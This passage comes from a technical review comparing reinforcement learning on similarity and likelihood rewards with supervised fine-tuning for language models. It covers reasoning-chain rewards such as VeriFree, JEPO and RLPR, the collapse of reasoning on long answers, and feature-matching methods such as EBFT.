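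To help determine whether the benefit comes from the updates or the texts, Jiang and colleagues had the 3B model trained with reinforcement learning answer the 10,000 prompts, then applied SFT to the base model with these answers. The resulting model scored 29.2, compared with 26.7 for SFT on the original references. SFT therefore recovers more than half of reinforcement learning's advantage when it has better texts to imitate, although in this case reinforcement learning had to produce those texts.

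Jiang and colleagues also measured how close each model's answers came to the references. SFT answers had slightly higher cosine similarity on training prompts (0.85 against 0.84), but reinforcement learning answers had higher similarity on new prompts (0.78 against 0.76). They attribute this to memorisation by SFT. The gap on new prompts is small, but a sceptic who considers reinforcement learning a noisier form of imitation would not expect its answers to resemble unseen references more closely.

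The answers also did not become noticeably more uniform, although a move towards the consensus output should make them so. With five sampled answers per prompt, Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap between answers to the same prompt, was 24.0 after training on similarity to references, 23.9 after training with a reward model, and 23.7 for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. One pass of training with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ probably leaves a model far from the optimum at which variety would disappear.

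### Short continuations and consensus rewards

Reinforcement learning can also do better when the texts are very short. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) adapts a 760-million-parameter model to each document during use by having it predict the next few tokens. Across 12 long-document tasks, the average score was 16.9 without this adaptation and 17.0 with SFT. A cosine reward raised it to 17.5 and an exact-match reward to 18.0. A model can often match a five-token continuation exactly, but it has almost no chance of doing so with a 300-token answer. The differences between the methods are small, and all the scores are low.

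*Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation* replaces outside references with the model's other samples and includes a random-reward control. On a learned measure of translation quality, averaged over six settings, training with the random reward scored 0.638, SFT on consensus outputs 0.672 and GRPO on consensus 0.719. On news summaries, GRPO's lead over SFT was clear with a Llama model (0.410 against 0.353) and slight with a Mistral model (0.247 against 0.235). Here both methods train the model toward the same consensus, so GRPO's lead doesn't come from better references.

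### Why BLEU looked better in one paper

The papers conflict over BLEU partly because they use different numbers of SFT passes and different prompts. Two other explanations, inferred from the published numbers, are plausible, but neither paper tests them.

One is that SFT gains more than BLEU does from good references. Chang and colleagues' pool was a mixture, with 45% of the texts written by people and the rest by models such as ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write every reference. Both papers report win rates on Arena-Hard, with the same judge and the same rival model. Using Chang and colleagues' longer SFT run, the win rates are:

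| Starting model and references | SFT | BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 31.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini | 53.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mixed | 15.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GPT-4o-mini | 27.3 | 26.6 |

Both methods did far better with the GPT-4o-mini references, which also came with twice as many prompts. SFT gained more on the 7B model, as the explanation predicts, but BLEU gained more on the 3B model. Results from Wang and colleagues' two collections support the explanation better. Moving from TULU to INFINITY raised the AlpacaEval win rate on the three models by 10.8, 12.7 and 23.0 points with SFT, and by 2.6, 9.9 and 16.8 points with the similarity reward. With the larger encoder, SFT gained more on two of the three models.

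The other explanation is that reinforcement learning stays closer to the starting model, so it loses less from poor references and gains less from good ones. Scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style knowledge, are a rough check on this. Llama scored 32.95 before training on TULU, 23.11 after SFT and 32.72 after reinforcement learning. Across all six combinations of model and collection, reinforcement learning with the smaller encoder stayed within 0.8 points of the starting score, while SFT lost between 0.1 and 9.8. For each model, SFT lost more on TULU, where reinforcement learning also had its larger lead on AlpacaEval. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, SFT raised the Qwen models' average on tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, so reinforcement learning on BLEU had no such loss to avoid. Their Llama result fits this explanation less well, because SFT lowered that average from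 69.3 to 68.0 but still beat BLEU on the open-ended benchmarks.

A model can keep the same exam score and still change in other ways, such as style. A bigger problem is that Wang and colleagues trained Llama with a learning rate 30 times higher for SFT than for reinforcement learning, so SFT at a lower rate might have preserved its MMLU-Pro score too. Running SFT at several learning rates on both TULU and INFINITY would show whether the advantage comes from reinforcement learning or from the lower learning rate.

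## What changes when the model reasons before it answers?

In most of the comparisons so far, the reference covered everything the model had to write, but it doesn't when the model writes a chain of thought first. For example, the prompt might be "Three pens cost 2 euros. How much do twelve pens cost?" and the reference "8 euros". Before answering, the model might write "Twelve pens are four sets of three, and four times 2 is 8." SFT can teach the model to write "8 euros" straight after the question, but the reference contains no reasoning for the model to imitate.

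Reinforcement learning can still use this reference by rewarding each sampled chain of thought according to how likely the model is to produce the reference after it. Nobody has to write or check the reasoning.

### Half of a demonstration

Suppose 20% of the model's chains of thought are sound, and after a sound one it gives the reference a probability of 0.9. The other 80% contain a mistake, such as "twelve times 2 is 24", and after those the probability is 0.01. The overall probability of the reference is the average over all chains $z$:

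$$\pi_\theta(y^*|x) = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z|x)\, \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)$$

This comes to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.188. The natural extension of SFT is to maximise the logarithm of this sum. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood with a hidden (or latent) variable, because the data show the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x) = \sum_z p(z|x,y^*)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z|x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\big]$$

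where $p(z|x,y^*)$ is the probability that the model had written $z$, given that it ended with the reference. The bracket is the SFT update for the chain of thought followed by the reference. Maximum likelihood therefore amounts to SFT on every possible chain, weighted by how well it explains the reference. In the example, sound chains are 20% of what the model writes but get 96% of the weight.

Training a model to match reference texts is still imitation learning when the model reasons first, but the references contain only the answers, so the model has to supply the reasoning itself. This also makes the objection that sampling only adds noise much weaker. When the reference shows everything the model must produce, SFT computes exactly the update that an exact-match reward estimates from samples. SFT can't do this when the reasoning is missing, because it would have to sum over every possible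 chain of reasoning.

### The two terms of the gradient

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, point out that samples don't give an unbiased estimate of this gradient either, because the logarithm is outside the sum. Their simplest remedy is to move it inside and maximise the average log-probability of the reference:

$$J = \sum_z \pi_\theta(z|x)\, \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)$$

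Both factors depend on the parameters, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\underbrace{\log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z|x)}_{\text{policy gradient on the reasoning}} + \underbrace{\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)}_{\text{SFT on the reference}}\big]$$

The first term is an ordinary policy gradient. It makes chains that lead to the reference more probable and, with a baseline, makes the others less probable. The second term is an SFT update that treats the sampled chain as part of the prompt. BLEU rewards have no second term, because BLEU doesn't depend on the model's parameters.

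Moving the logarithm inside changes the objective. By Jensen's inequality, $J$ cannot exceed the true log-probability. The gap is a KL divergence between the chains the model writes and those that best explain the reference. In the pens example, the true log-probability is ln 0.188, or −1.67, while $J$ is −3.71. The faulty chains account for nearly all of $J$ because the logarithm of 0.01 is very low.

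Another drawback of the SFT term is that it trains the model to answer "8 euros" even after the faulty reasoning "twelve times 2 is 24". Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, suspect that this encourages poor reasoning, since the model learns to give the right answer whatever it has just written. If the answer were a single token, the SFT term would raise its logit by 0.99 times the learning rate after a faulty chain, and by only 0.10 times the learning rate after a sound one.

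### Different ways to score the reasoning

Zhou and colleagues' method, VeriFree, uses the probability of the reference as the reward, without the logarithm. The gradient has the same two terms, but now the probability multiplies both:

$$\nabla J_{\text{VeriFree}} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z|x) + \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z)\big)\big]$$

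A faulty reasoning chain now barely affects the SFT term. For one prompt, this gradient is the maximum-likelihood gradient multiplied by the overall probability of the reference, as with the exact-match reward earlier.

VeriFree also has the same expected update as ordinary reinforcement learning that samples an answer and gives a reward of 1 for an exact match, but with less noise. The ordinary update varies with both the sampled chain and the answer sampled after it. VeriFree replaces the sampled answer's contribution with its exact average given the chain. This removes the average variance within each chain, which can't be negative, and leaves only the variance of that average across chains. Tang and colleagues prove that the result still holds when each rollout's baseline is the average reward of the others.

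The reduction in variance can be small, though. In the pens example, the variance of the reward falls from 0.153 to 0.127, because most of the variance comes from whether the chain is sound. The credit assignment problem also remains, since every token of the chain still shares one reward.

Tang and colleagues' full method, JEPO, keeps the logarithm but applies it to the average over several chains:

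$$\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y^*|x,z_i)\Big)$$

The expected value of this estimate approaches the true log-probability as $n$ grows. In the example, it is −3.71 with one chain and −2.61 with four. Using more chains also reduces the problem with the SFT term, because each chain's share of that term is proportional to the probability it gives the reference. If one of the four chains is sound, it gets 97% of the term. But all four are faulty 41% of the time, and then the model still trains on the right answer after wrong reasoning.

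*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens instead of multiplying them. In its example, a three-token reference has probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The first may be low because the model favoured a synonym. If it rises to 0.05, the product becomes five times as large, while the mean only goes from 0.54 to 0.55. RLPR then subtracts the score that the reference gets without any reasoning and sets negative results to zero. Under GRPO, the subtraction alone would change nothing, since it is the same for every rollout of a prompt. But setting negative results to zero gives the same score to all chains that do worse than no reasoning.

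RLPR's update has no supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term, so the model never trains directly on the reference. The update applies the reward to the model's chain of reasoning and to its own sampled answer. The reference only determines which reasoning the model should repeat.

*NOVER* (2025) uses perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower values are better. It also divides the exponent by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, so a longer chain scores better than a shorter one that makes the reference equally likely. A separate proxy model computes the perplexity. This step takes only about 5% of the training time because it doesn't generate any text.

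*Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (2025) introduces the last variant, VR-CLI, which trains a model to plan the next chapter of an existing book. The reward is the percentage by which the plan lowers the perplexity of the real next chapter. If the plan reduces it from 10 to 9, the reward is 10%. A plan that makes the real chapter less likely gets a negative reward.

| Method | Reward for the reasoning | SFT term on the reference |
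|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | log-probability of the reference | full weight after every chain |
| JEPO | log of the average probability over several chains | shared among the chains by probability |
| VeriFree | probability of the reference | weighted by that probability |
| RLPR | mean token probability, less the score without reasoning | none |
| VR-CLI | percentage improvement in perplexity | none |

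### Short answers

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared most of these rewards with SFT and with ordinary reinforcement learning that pays for a correct final answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct on about 7,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems with short answers, and sampled 32 chains per problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved, first when the model always picks its most probable answer token (greedy) and then when it samples the answer. It also gives the perplexity of the reference answers:

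| | Llama, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, perplexity | Qwen, greedy | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 | 21.2 | 16.6 | 8.9 |
| SFT, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 | 55.9 | 55.4 | 8.3 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 | 56.8 | 44.2 | 1.6 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 | 56.5 | 53.3 | 5.9 |
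| Mean token probability (as in RLPR) | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 | 57.4 | 47.3 | 2.0 |

With greedy decoding, a model trained with the log-probability reward solves about three times as many problems as one trained with SFT on the same questions and final answers. The two methods produce very different models because a 3-billion-parameter model can't work out most competition problems in one step. A model with unlimited capacity could give every reference answer a probability of one without reasoning first, so the two methods could then reach the same optimum.

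However, the comparison mostly measures the value of reasoning. Kwiatkowski and colleagues removed the written solutions from the data, so SFT trained the model only on final answers, and it learned to give them immediately. A developer who had the solutions would train on them, as Tang and colleagues did with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a harder set of maths problems. SFT on the written solutions made the model worse at first, because the solutions did not follow the step-by-step format it was used to. The model then improved, but still did worse than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

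Some of the gain over the starting model may also come from learning the expected answer format. The test required an exact match, so "1.6" would count as wrong if the reference was "8/5".

The perplexity columns are more direct evidence on the sceptic's claim. SFT trains specifically to make the references likely, yet the log-probability reward makes them more likely than SFT does on test problems for both models. The same was true on DeepScaleR, a larger set of maths problems, where perplexity was 2.3 against SFT's 2.7 for Llama and 1.8 against 2.1 for Qwen. We would not expect a merely noisier version of SFT to beat SFT on its own loss. The comparison also slightly favours SFT, because the reasoning models' perplexity comes from a single chain per problem, which makes the references look less likely than they are.

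The log-probability reward does much worse when the model samples its answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that the logarithm heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This improves perplexity, but sampling then often picks a wrong answer. A probability reward is almost the same whether the right answer has a probability of 0.01 or zero, so the model can concentrate probability on the answer it rates most likely. They think this explains why Tang and colleagues, who sampled answers at a temperature of 1, found the simple log-probability reward weaker.

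Differences among the rewards are small and not very consistent. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that, with 32 chains, all the likelihood rewards beat the reward for correct answers under greedy decoding. But in their results for Qwen on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward scored slightly lower than the reward for correct answers, at 37.9 against 38.3. They ran each method only twice. With four chains per problem, JEPO scored higher than the simple log-probability reward in three of four cases and slightly lower in the other, and they don't think the difference is strong enough to justify JEPO's added complexity.

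Yu and colleagues report a clearer ranking. Their RLPR model, trained from Qwen2.5-7B, averaged 53.6 on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 52.6 for a model trained with a rule-based check of the answer and 49.4 for VeriFree. But they trained the VeriFree model themselves, using its official code, and the reward may not explain the whole difference. RLPR also drops prompts on which all rollouts score about the same, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found the two kinds of reward within about one point of each other on greedy answers.

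### Long answers

The results are quite different when the reference is long. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same two models on about 50,000 mathematical proofs and, separately, on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a collection of general instructions with mostly long answers. No program can check these answers, so they measured only how likely the trained model makes unseen references. The table gives the average log-probability per token, with values closer to zero being better, and the length of the reasoning in tokens:

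| | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −1.2871 | −1.1838 | −1.3493 | −1.3968 |
| SFT, no reasoning | −1.1127 | −1.0172 | −0.9381 | −0.8905 |
| Log-probability reward | −1.1124 | −1.0174 | −0.9397 | −0.8903 |
| Probability reward | −1.2859 | −1.1862 | −1.5772 | −1.2982 |
| Reasoning length before training | 474 | 226 | 134 | 84 |
| Reasoning length after log-probability reward | 9 | 5 | 14 | 17 |

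Training with the log-probability reward matches SFT almost to the third decimal place because the model has stopped reasoning. Five of the remaining tokens are markers around an empty chain of thought. Without a chain of thought, only the SFT term is left, so the method becomes SFT but uses more compute. This case fits the sceptic's view well, since the method is only imitating the reference texts.

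The probability reward fails because the probability of a long reference is so close to zero after any chain of thought that the model has almost nothing to learn from. RLPR avoids this by using the mean token probability, but the trained model ends slightly behind SFT and also loses its reasoning.

### Why the reasoning disappears

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems and compared each chain's length with the log-probability of the reference. Within the same proof problem, longer chains tended to make the reference less likely. Pooling all the problems hid this pattern, but GRPO and similar methods compare chains only within a prompt, so they reward the shorter ones. The starting model also gave the reference a higher probability directly after the question than after one of its own chains.

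On MATH, the reasoning also became shorter early in training under the log-probability rewards, but its length recovered as the model learned to use it. The length never recovered when the answers were long.

They tried three remedies:

- **A KL penalty** towards the starting model kept the reasoning longer, but the references became less likely as the penalty increased.
- **A length penalty** took away reward for every token below a minimum, which they varied from 100 to 500 tokens. It had the same drawback.
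- **A warm start** first trained the model with SFT to write the reference after a chain of thought, without training the chain itself. Subsequent reinforcement learning kept about 100 to 200 tokens of reasoning, but the result still only matched SFT.

The warm start is the most informative of these. It shows that the model can keep reasoning without losing anything, but that this reasoning doesn't make the references noticeably more likely.

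Kwiatkowski and colleagues offer two possible explanations and call neither complete. Long chains may take longer to learn from, because one reward has to cover more tokens. Short chains would then do better early in training and lose this advantage once long ones caught up. But then the length penalties should have helped, and the reward without a logarithm should have caused the same early shortening on MATH, which it didn't. Alternatively, a long answer may give the model room to reason inside its layers as it writes, which an answer of a few tokens does not.

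The way these methods score a long reference may also contribute, though nobody has tested this. The model predicts each token of a proof from all the earlier tokens, so after a few lines the reference reveals the approach. A chain of thought can then help mainly with the opening. Suppose a good plan doubles the probability of each of the first ten tokens in a 300-token proof. The average log-probability per token rises by only 0.02, while SFT raised it by 0.17 for Llama. The plan might still greatly help a model that has to write the whole proof itself, but it would barely raise this reward.

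### Evidence that longer training helps

Tang and colleagues report a better result for JEPO on a similar collection of about 58,000 proofs. Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters gave unseen proofs a higher probability when trained with JEPO than after the same number of passes with SFT, and they levelled off at a better value. JEPO needed its SFT term, because without it the 70-billion-parameter model stopped improving at a worse level. On MATH, by contrast, a small weight on this term worked best, because a large one led the model to memorise answers regardless of its reasoning, much as Zhou and colleagues feared.

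Kwiatkowski and colleagues attribute the different outcome to training that lasted about ten times as long, with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Their own models were also smaller. They accept that JEPO may work on long answers, but with much more compute than reinforcement learning needs on short ones.

The advantage over SFT is hard to judge, however. JEPO uses more computation for the same number of passes, since it generates four chains of thought for every proof and SFT generates none. Tang and colleagues also describe one learning rate for all their experiments, 4 × 10⁻⁷, which is 1/25 of the rate in the other paper and may be too low for SFT. They show the gain only as log-probability curves, and nobody checked whether the trained models write better proofs.

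In more recent work on short answers, Piao and Park (2026, *GeneralThinker*) start from the log-probability reward and then adjust the credit for each token of the reasoning. They show the model the reference answer and compare the probability it then assigns to each token of its reasoning with the probability assigned by the starting model without the answer. Tokens that fit the answer better get more credit. They limit the adjustment so that it can never turn a reward into a penalty.

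| | Maths and science | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Log-probability reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| With credit for each token | 34.0 | 37.0 |

More than half of the improvement in the first column comes from a single maths contest, on which accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. If long chains of reasoning disappear because credit is too coarse, this method might help keep them. But Piao and Park used only short final answers, where the reasoning recovers anyway.

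VR-CLI might also avoid a return to SFT on long texts, because its update doesn't train the model on the chapter itself. An empty plan wouldn't make the real chapter any more likely, so it would earn no reward. But if most plans made the chapter less likely, the reward would still favour writing as little as possible.

### Similarity at every step

Some references contain worked steps but not the thinking that led to each one. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* lets the model reason privately before it writes each step, then rewards the step for its similarity to the expert's. SFT on the same solutions would train the model to write each step without reasoning first.

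The paper reports that this method taught small models difficult problems that SFT on the expert solutions had failed to teach them, and that SFT tended to overfit the long solutions. The reward is text similarity rather than likelihood, so the method includes no SFT term. Each target is only one step long, and the model reasons privately just before producing it. This may make the reasoning more useful than a single chain of thought before a whole proof, but the comparison with SFT doesn't separate the effect of shorter targets from that of the reasoning.

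## Can reinforcement learning imitate more faithfully than supervised fine-tuning?

Reinforcement learning on similarity to reference texts is largely a form of imitation, because the reward measures only how close a rollout comes to a demonstration. This doesn't imply that it is a worse version of SFT, since SFT is only the simplest kind of imitation learning. Researchers in fields such as robotics have long used reinforcement learning to match a demonstrator's behaviour as a whole.

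Unlike behaviour cloning, methods that match whole behaviour let the learner act, then compare its behaviour with the demonstrations. Feature matching measures chosen properties of both and trains the learner until their averages agree. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrations would be the best behaviour, then optimises that reward. Adversarial imitation trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrations from the learner's behaviour, and rewards the learner when the discriminator can't. For a language model, a situation is the text so far and an action is the next token. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) shows that one measure of the difference between two behaviours splits into the SFT loss and a second term for the mismatch behind exposure bias, between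 the prefixes the model writes and those in the references.

### A reward that depends on the model's other samples

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, apply feature matching to language models and call their method energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT). A network turns each text $y$, together with its prompt, into a vector $\phi(y)$. The loss for a prompt is the squared distance between two average vectors:

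$$L_{FM} = \big\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\phi(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y^* \sim p}[\phi(y^*)] \,\big\rVert^2$$

The first average is over texts that the model writes, the second over references. Differentiating the loss gives an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

$$R(y) = \underbrace{2\,\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y^*)}_{\text{alignment}} - \underbrace{2\,\phi(y)\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_\theta}[\phi(y')]}_{\text{diversity}}$$

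The alignment term is the rollout's similarity to the reference. The diversity term subtracts the rollout's similarity to the model's other outputs, which the method estimates from the other rollouts for the same prompt.

A plain similarity reward doesn't depend on how often the model writes a text, so it favours the consensus output. The diversity term lowers the reward for a text the more often the model writes it or something like it.

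In the herb example, people gave answers A, B and C with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and plain similarity favoured the compromise D. Suppose the similarities in that example are dot products of feature vectors, and the model has learned to write D nearly every time:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the references | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Similarity to the model's outputs (nearly always D) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
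| Reward (twice the difference) | −0.36 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.60 |

D now has the lowest reward, so training makes it less probable. If the model writes A, B and C in the same proportions as people do, every answer is equally similar to the model's outputs and to the references. All four rewards are then zero, so training no longer changes the model. No other mixture of these four answers has a loss of zero, so the optimum is the reference distribution, as with SFT.

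The diversity term also fixes the exact-match reward, under which the best policy was to write A every time. If $\phi$ gives every possible output its own dimension, the loss becomes $\sum_y (\pi_\theta(y|x) - p(y|x))^2$, which is smallest when the two distributions are equal.

Jelassi and colleagues also work out the optimum with a KL penalty towards the starting model, although they don't use one in their experiments. It has the form

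$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_0(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(w \cdot \phi(y)\big)$$

for some vector $w$. With a plain similarity reward, $w$ points towards the mean of the reference vectors, which again favours the consensus. With the full diversity term, $w$ is the vector that makes the references most probable, within a length limit that depends on the penalty. This is maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, applied to a restricted family of models. Reinforcement learning on similarity can therefore have the same aim as SFT, if the reward also takes account of what else the model writes.

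The guarantee depends on the features, because the loss compares only averages. The vectors all have the same length, so the average of several different ones is shorter than any of them. A model that writes only one text therefore can't match the average of several different references. But a wrong mixture of texts might match it, because there are vastly more possible texts than the few thousand numbers in a vector. Jelassi and colleagues only hypothesise that their features come close to being rich enough for the guarantee to hold.

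### How EBFT differs in practice

The feature network is a frozen copy of the starting model, and its vectors combine activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the layers. Unlike a separate encoder, it adds almost no outside information, so outside knowledge can't explain an advantage over SFT.

The method also scores very short pieces of text. In the coding experiments, the model writes four eight-token continuations from every eighth token of the reference, and the reward compares each one with the reference's next eight tokens. A text of 1,024 tokens provides about 127 starting points, so the feedback is much denser than one score for the whole text. However, the model never has to continue from more than seven tokens of its own writing. For translation, the continuations are only four tokens long.

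Jelassi and colleagues also change the diversity term. To stop a few directions from dominating the similarity, they rescale the vectors using the four rollouts for each starting point, a step called whitening. They prove that with so few rollouts and so many dimensions, whitening makes the similarity between any two different rollouts zero. In practice, the diversity term therefore penalises only repeats. If two of the four rollouts are identical, each loses 1.33 points, and if all four are identical, each loses 2. The alignment term, which they normalise separately, can add at most 2. They acknowledge that the whitened reward doesn't exactly minimise any loss, so the guarantee covers only the version without whitening, although their main results use whitening.

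Even so, the diversity term seems to work as the theory predicts. Jelassi and colleagues multiplied it by 0, 0.5 or 1 and kept the rest of the reward unchanged. For the herb example, with the reward in its original form, the optimal probabilities at each setting are:

| Weight of the diversity term | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain similarity) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
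| 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

So half the diversity term is not enough to keep A, the most common answer, from disappearing. In the experiments without an added SFT loss, a diversity weight of 0 or 0.5 made the held-out references less and less likely during training, while a weight of 1 made them more likely. The lower weights also gave somewhat worse results on the tasks. This is the closest available comparison between plain similarity and distribution matching, because the scorer and the references stay the same.

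### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions with reference solutions, and separately on raw Python code. They also trained Llama-3.2-1B on human translations. A third method used a reward specific to the task: passing unit tests for the programming questions and BLEU for translation. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality, and lower cross-entropy means that held-out references are more likely:

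| | Starting model | SFT | EBFT | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming questions, accuracy | 0.484 | 0.483 | 0.548 | 0.535 |
| Programming questions, cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.207 | 0.774 |
| Raw code, accuracy | 0.473 | 0.504 | 0.548 | – |
| Raw code, cross-entropy | 0.631 | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Translation, COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.697 |
| Translation, BLEU | 0.074 | 0.160 | 0.182 | 0.176 |
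| Translation, cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 1.670 | 2.454 |

The accuracy and translation scores are for greedy decoding. The most surprising result is that EBFT reached a lower cross-entropy than SFT, which is trained to minimise cross-entropy. The log-probability reward also achieved a lower cross-entropy than SFT on maths problems.

Some of the EBFT runs also included the SFT loss with a small weight, and the 0.207 figure apparently comes from one of them. Without any SFT loss, cross-entropy on the programming questions still fell to about 0.25, compared with 0.289 for SFT. Jelassi and colleagues explain this by showing that whitened feature matching approximates the SFT loss when the model is already close to the references' distribution. This could explain why the two losses fall together, but not why training on an approximation of the SFT loss lowers cross-entropy more than training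 on the SFT loss itself.

They also measured the feature-matching loss on texts of different lengths. After SFT, the loss grew with length. It would grow even for a perfect model, because longer texts vary more, so comparing the methods is more informative than looking at how fast the loss grows. EBFT had the lowest loss at every length, and the gap widened on longer texts even though it had trained on only eight tokens at a time. The model rewarded for passing unit tests had a higher loss than the starting model.

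EBFT's performance seems to depend little on what its feature network has learned about language. Replacing the network's trained weights with random ones hurt performance only modestly, and using a 7-billion-parameter model instead gave similar results to the original network. A random network still tends to give similar vectors to texts that share tokens, so it may serve as a rough measure of overlap. Removing whitening hurt performance much more, and so did averaging the features over all tokens instead of taking them from the last one. EBFT's advantage therefore probably comes more from how it samples and compares texts than from what the feature network has learned about meaning.

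The SFT baseline is less convincing. SFT did not change accuracy on programming questions. Jelassi and colleagues tried two learning-rate schedules and two batch sizes for SFT, but EBFT updated the model after every 16 references and SFT only after every 64 or 128. EBFT therefore made at least four times as many updates in one pass. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, giving SFT more updates was enough for it to overtake BLEU on two models. One pass of EBFT on the programming questions also took about 36 hours, with code that its developers describe as under-optimised, while SFT took half an hour on a single GPU.

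EBFT's lead in translation comes entirely from one of three test sets, a collection of noisy Reddit comments, where EBFT scored 0.737 on COMET and SFT scored 0.703. SFT was slightly ahead on the main benchmark, 0.747 to 0.740, and the two were almost equal on film subtitles. EBFT also improved models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, raising greedy accuracy on one programming benchmark from 0.37 to 0.60 and from 0.55 to 0.69, but those experiments had no SFT comparison. Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. Mathematically, reinforcement learning can aim at the same distribution as SFT, but the evidence that it gets closer in practice comes from one paper and two small models.

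### BLEU in the same experiment

The BLEU-trained translation model is a useful comparison because it used the same references without a diversity term. Trained from the untuned model, it beat SFT on BLEU, the score it trained on, but lost on COMET. It also assigned the held-out references much lower probability than it had before training.

The gain from drawing several translations and keeping the best one shows how much the outputs vary. With 16 samples instead of one, average COMET rose by 0.099 for SFT, 0.082 for EBFT and 0.070 for the BLEU-trained model. The smallest gain, for the BLEU-trained model, fits a move towards the consensus. EBFT also gained less than SFT, perhaps partly because its single translations were already better.

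In one example, the BLEU-trained model translated "Then there are no more available rooms" into French as a sentence meaning that there are more rooms. Dropping the negation barely reduces word overlap, much like swapping "gas" and "sugar" in the bread example. The EBFT model kept the negation, but Jelassi and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate their method's strengths.

Reinforcement learning with BLEU as the reward worked better after one pass of SFT. The model then reached a COMET score of 0.724, slightly above SFT alone, and a BLEU score of 0.195, the highest of any method. EBFT after SFT scored 0.734 on COMET and 0.185 on BLEU. So even a plain similarity reward can improve a model that already imitates well, though the BLEU-trained model's cross-entropy was still 2.311, far worse than after SFT alone.

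### Inferring a reward from the references

Inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation learn their reward, where EBFT uses fixed features. Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted one inverse method, IQLearn, so that it needs no rollouts at all. Its loss is the SFT loss plus a penalty:

$$\sum_t \Big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid y^*_{<t}, x) + \lambda\,\big(z_t - \gamma\, v_{t+1}\big)^2\Big]$$

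Here $z_t$ is the logit of the reference token, $v_{t+1}$ is the logarithm of the sum of all exponentiated logits at the next position, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged, so SFT doesn't determine the logits' overall level. The penalty uses this free constant to link each reference token's logit to the logits at the next position. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is plain SFT.

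On summarisation, school maths and translation, this brought small gains over SFT and more varied outputs. Adding rollouts made the outputs considerably more varied but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues think this is because a language model can't take back a wrong token, so it has little to learn about recovering from mistakes. Adversarial imitation was harder to train. On the T5 models, it had to start from an SFT checkpoint and keep the SFT loss in its objective, and on PaLM 2 it was very difficult to keep stable. These 2024 results suggest that some of the benefit of matching whole texts doesn't require reinforcement learning on samples.

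Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, take a simpler approach. They first apply SFT to the references, then continue with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic and limits the size of each update. The reward is the log-ratio between the SFT model and the pretrained model:

$$R(y) = \log \frac{\pi_{SFT}(y|x)}{\pi_{pre}(y|x)}$$

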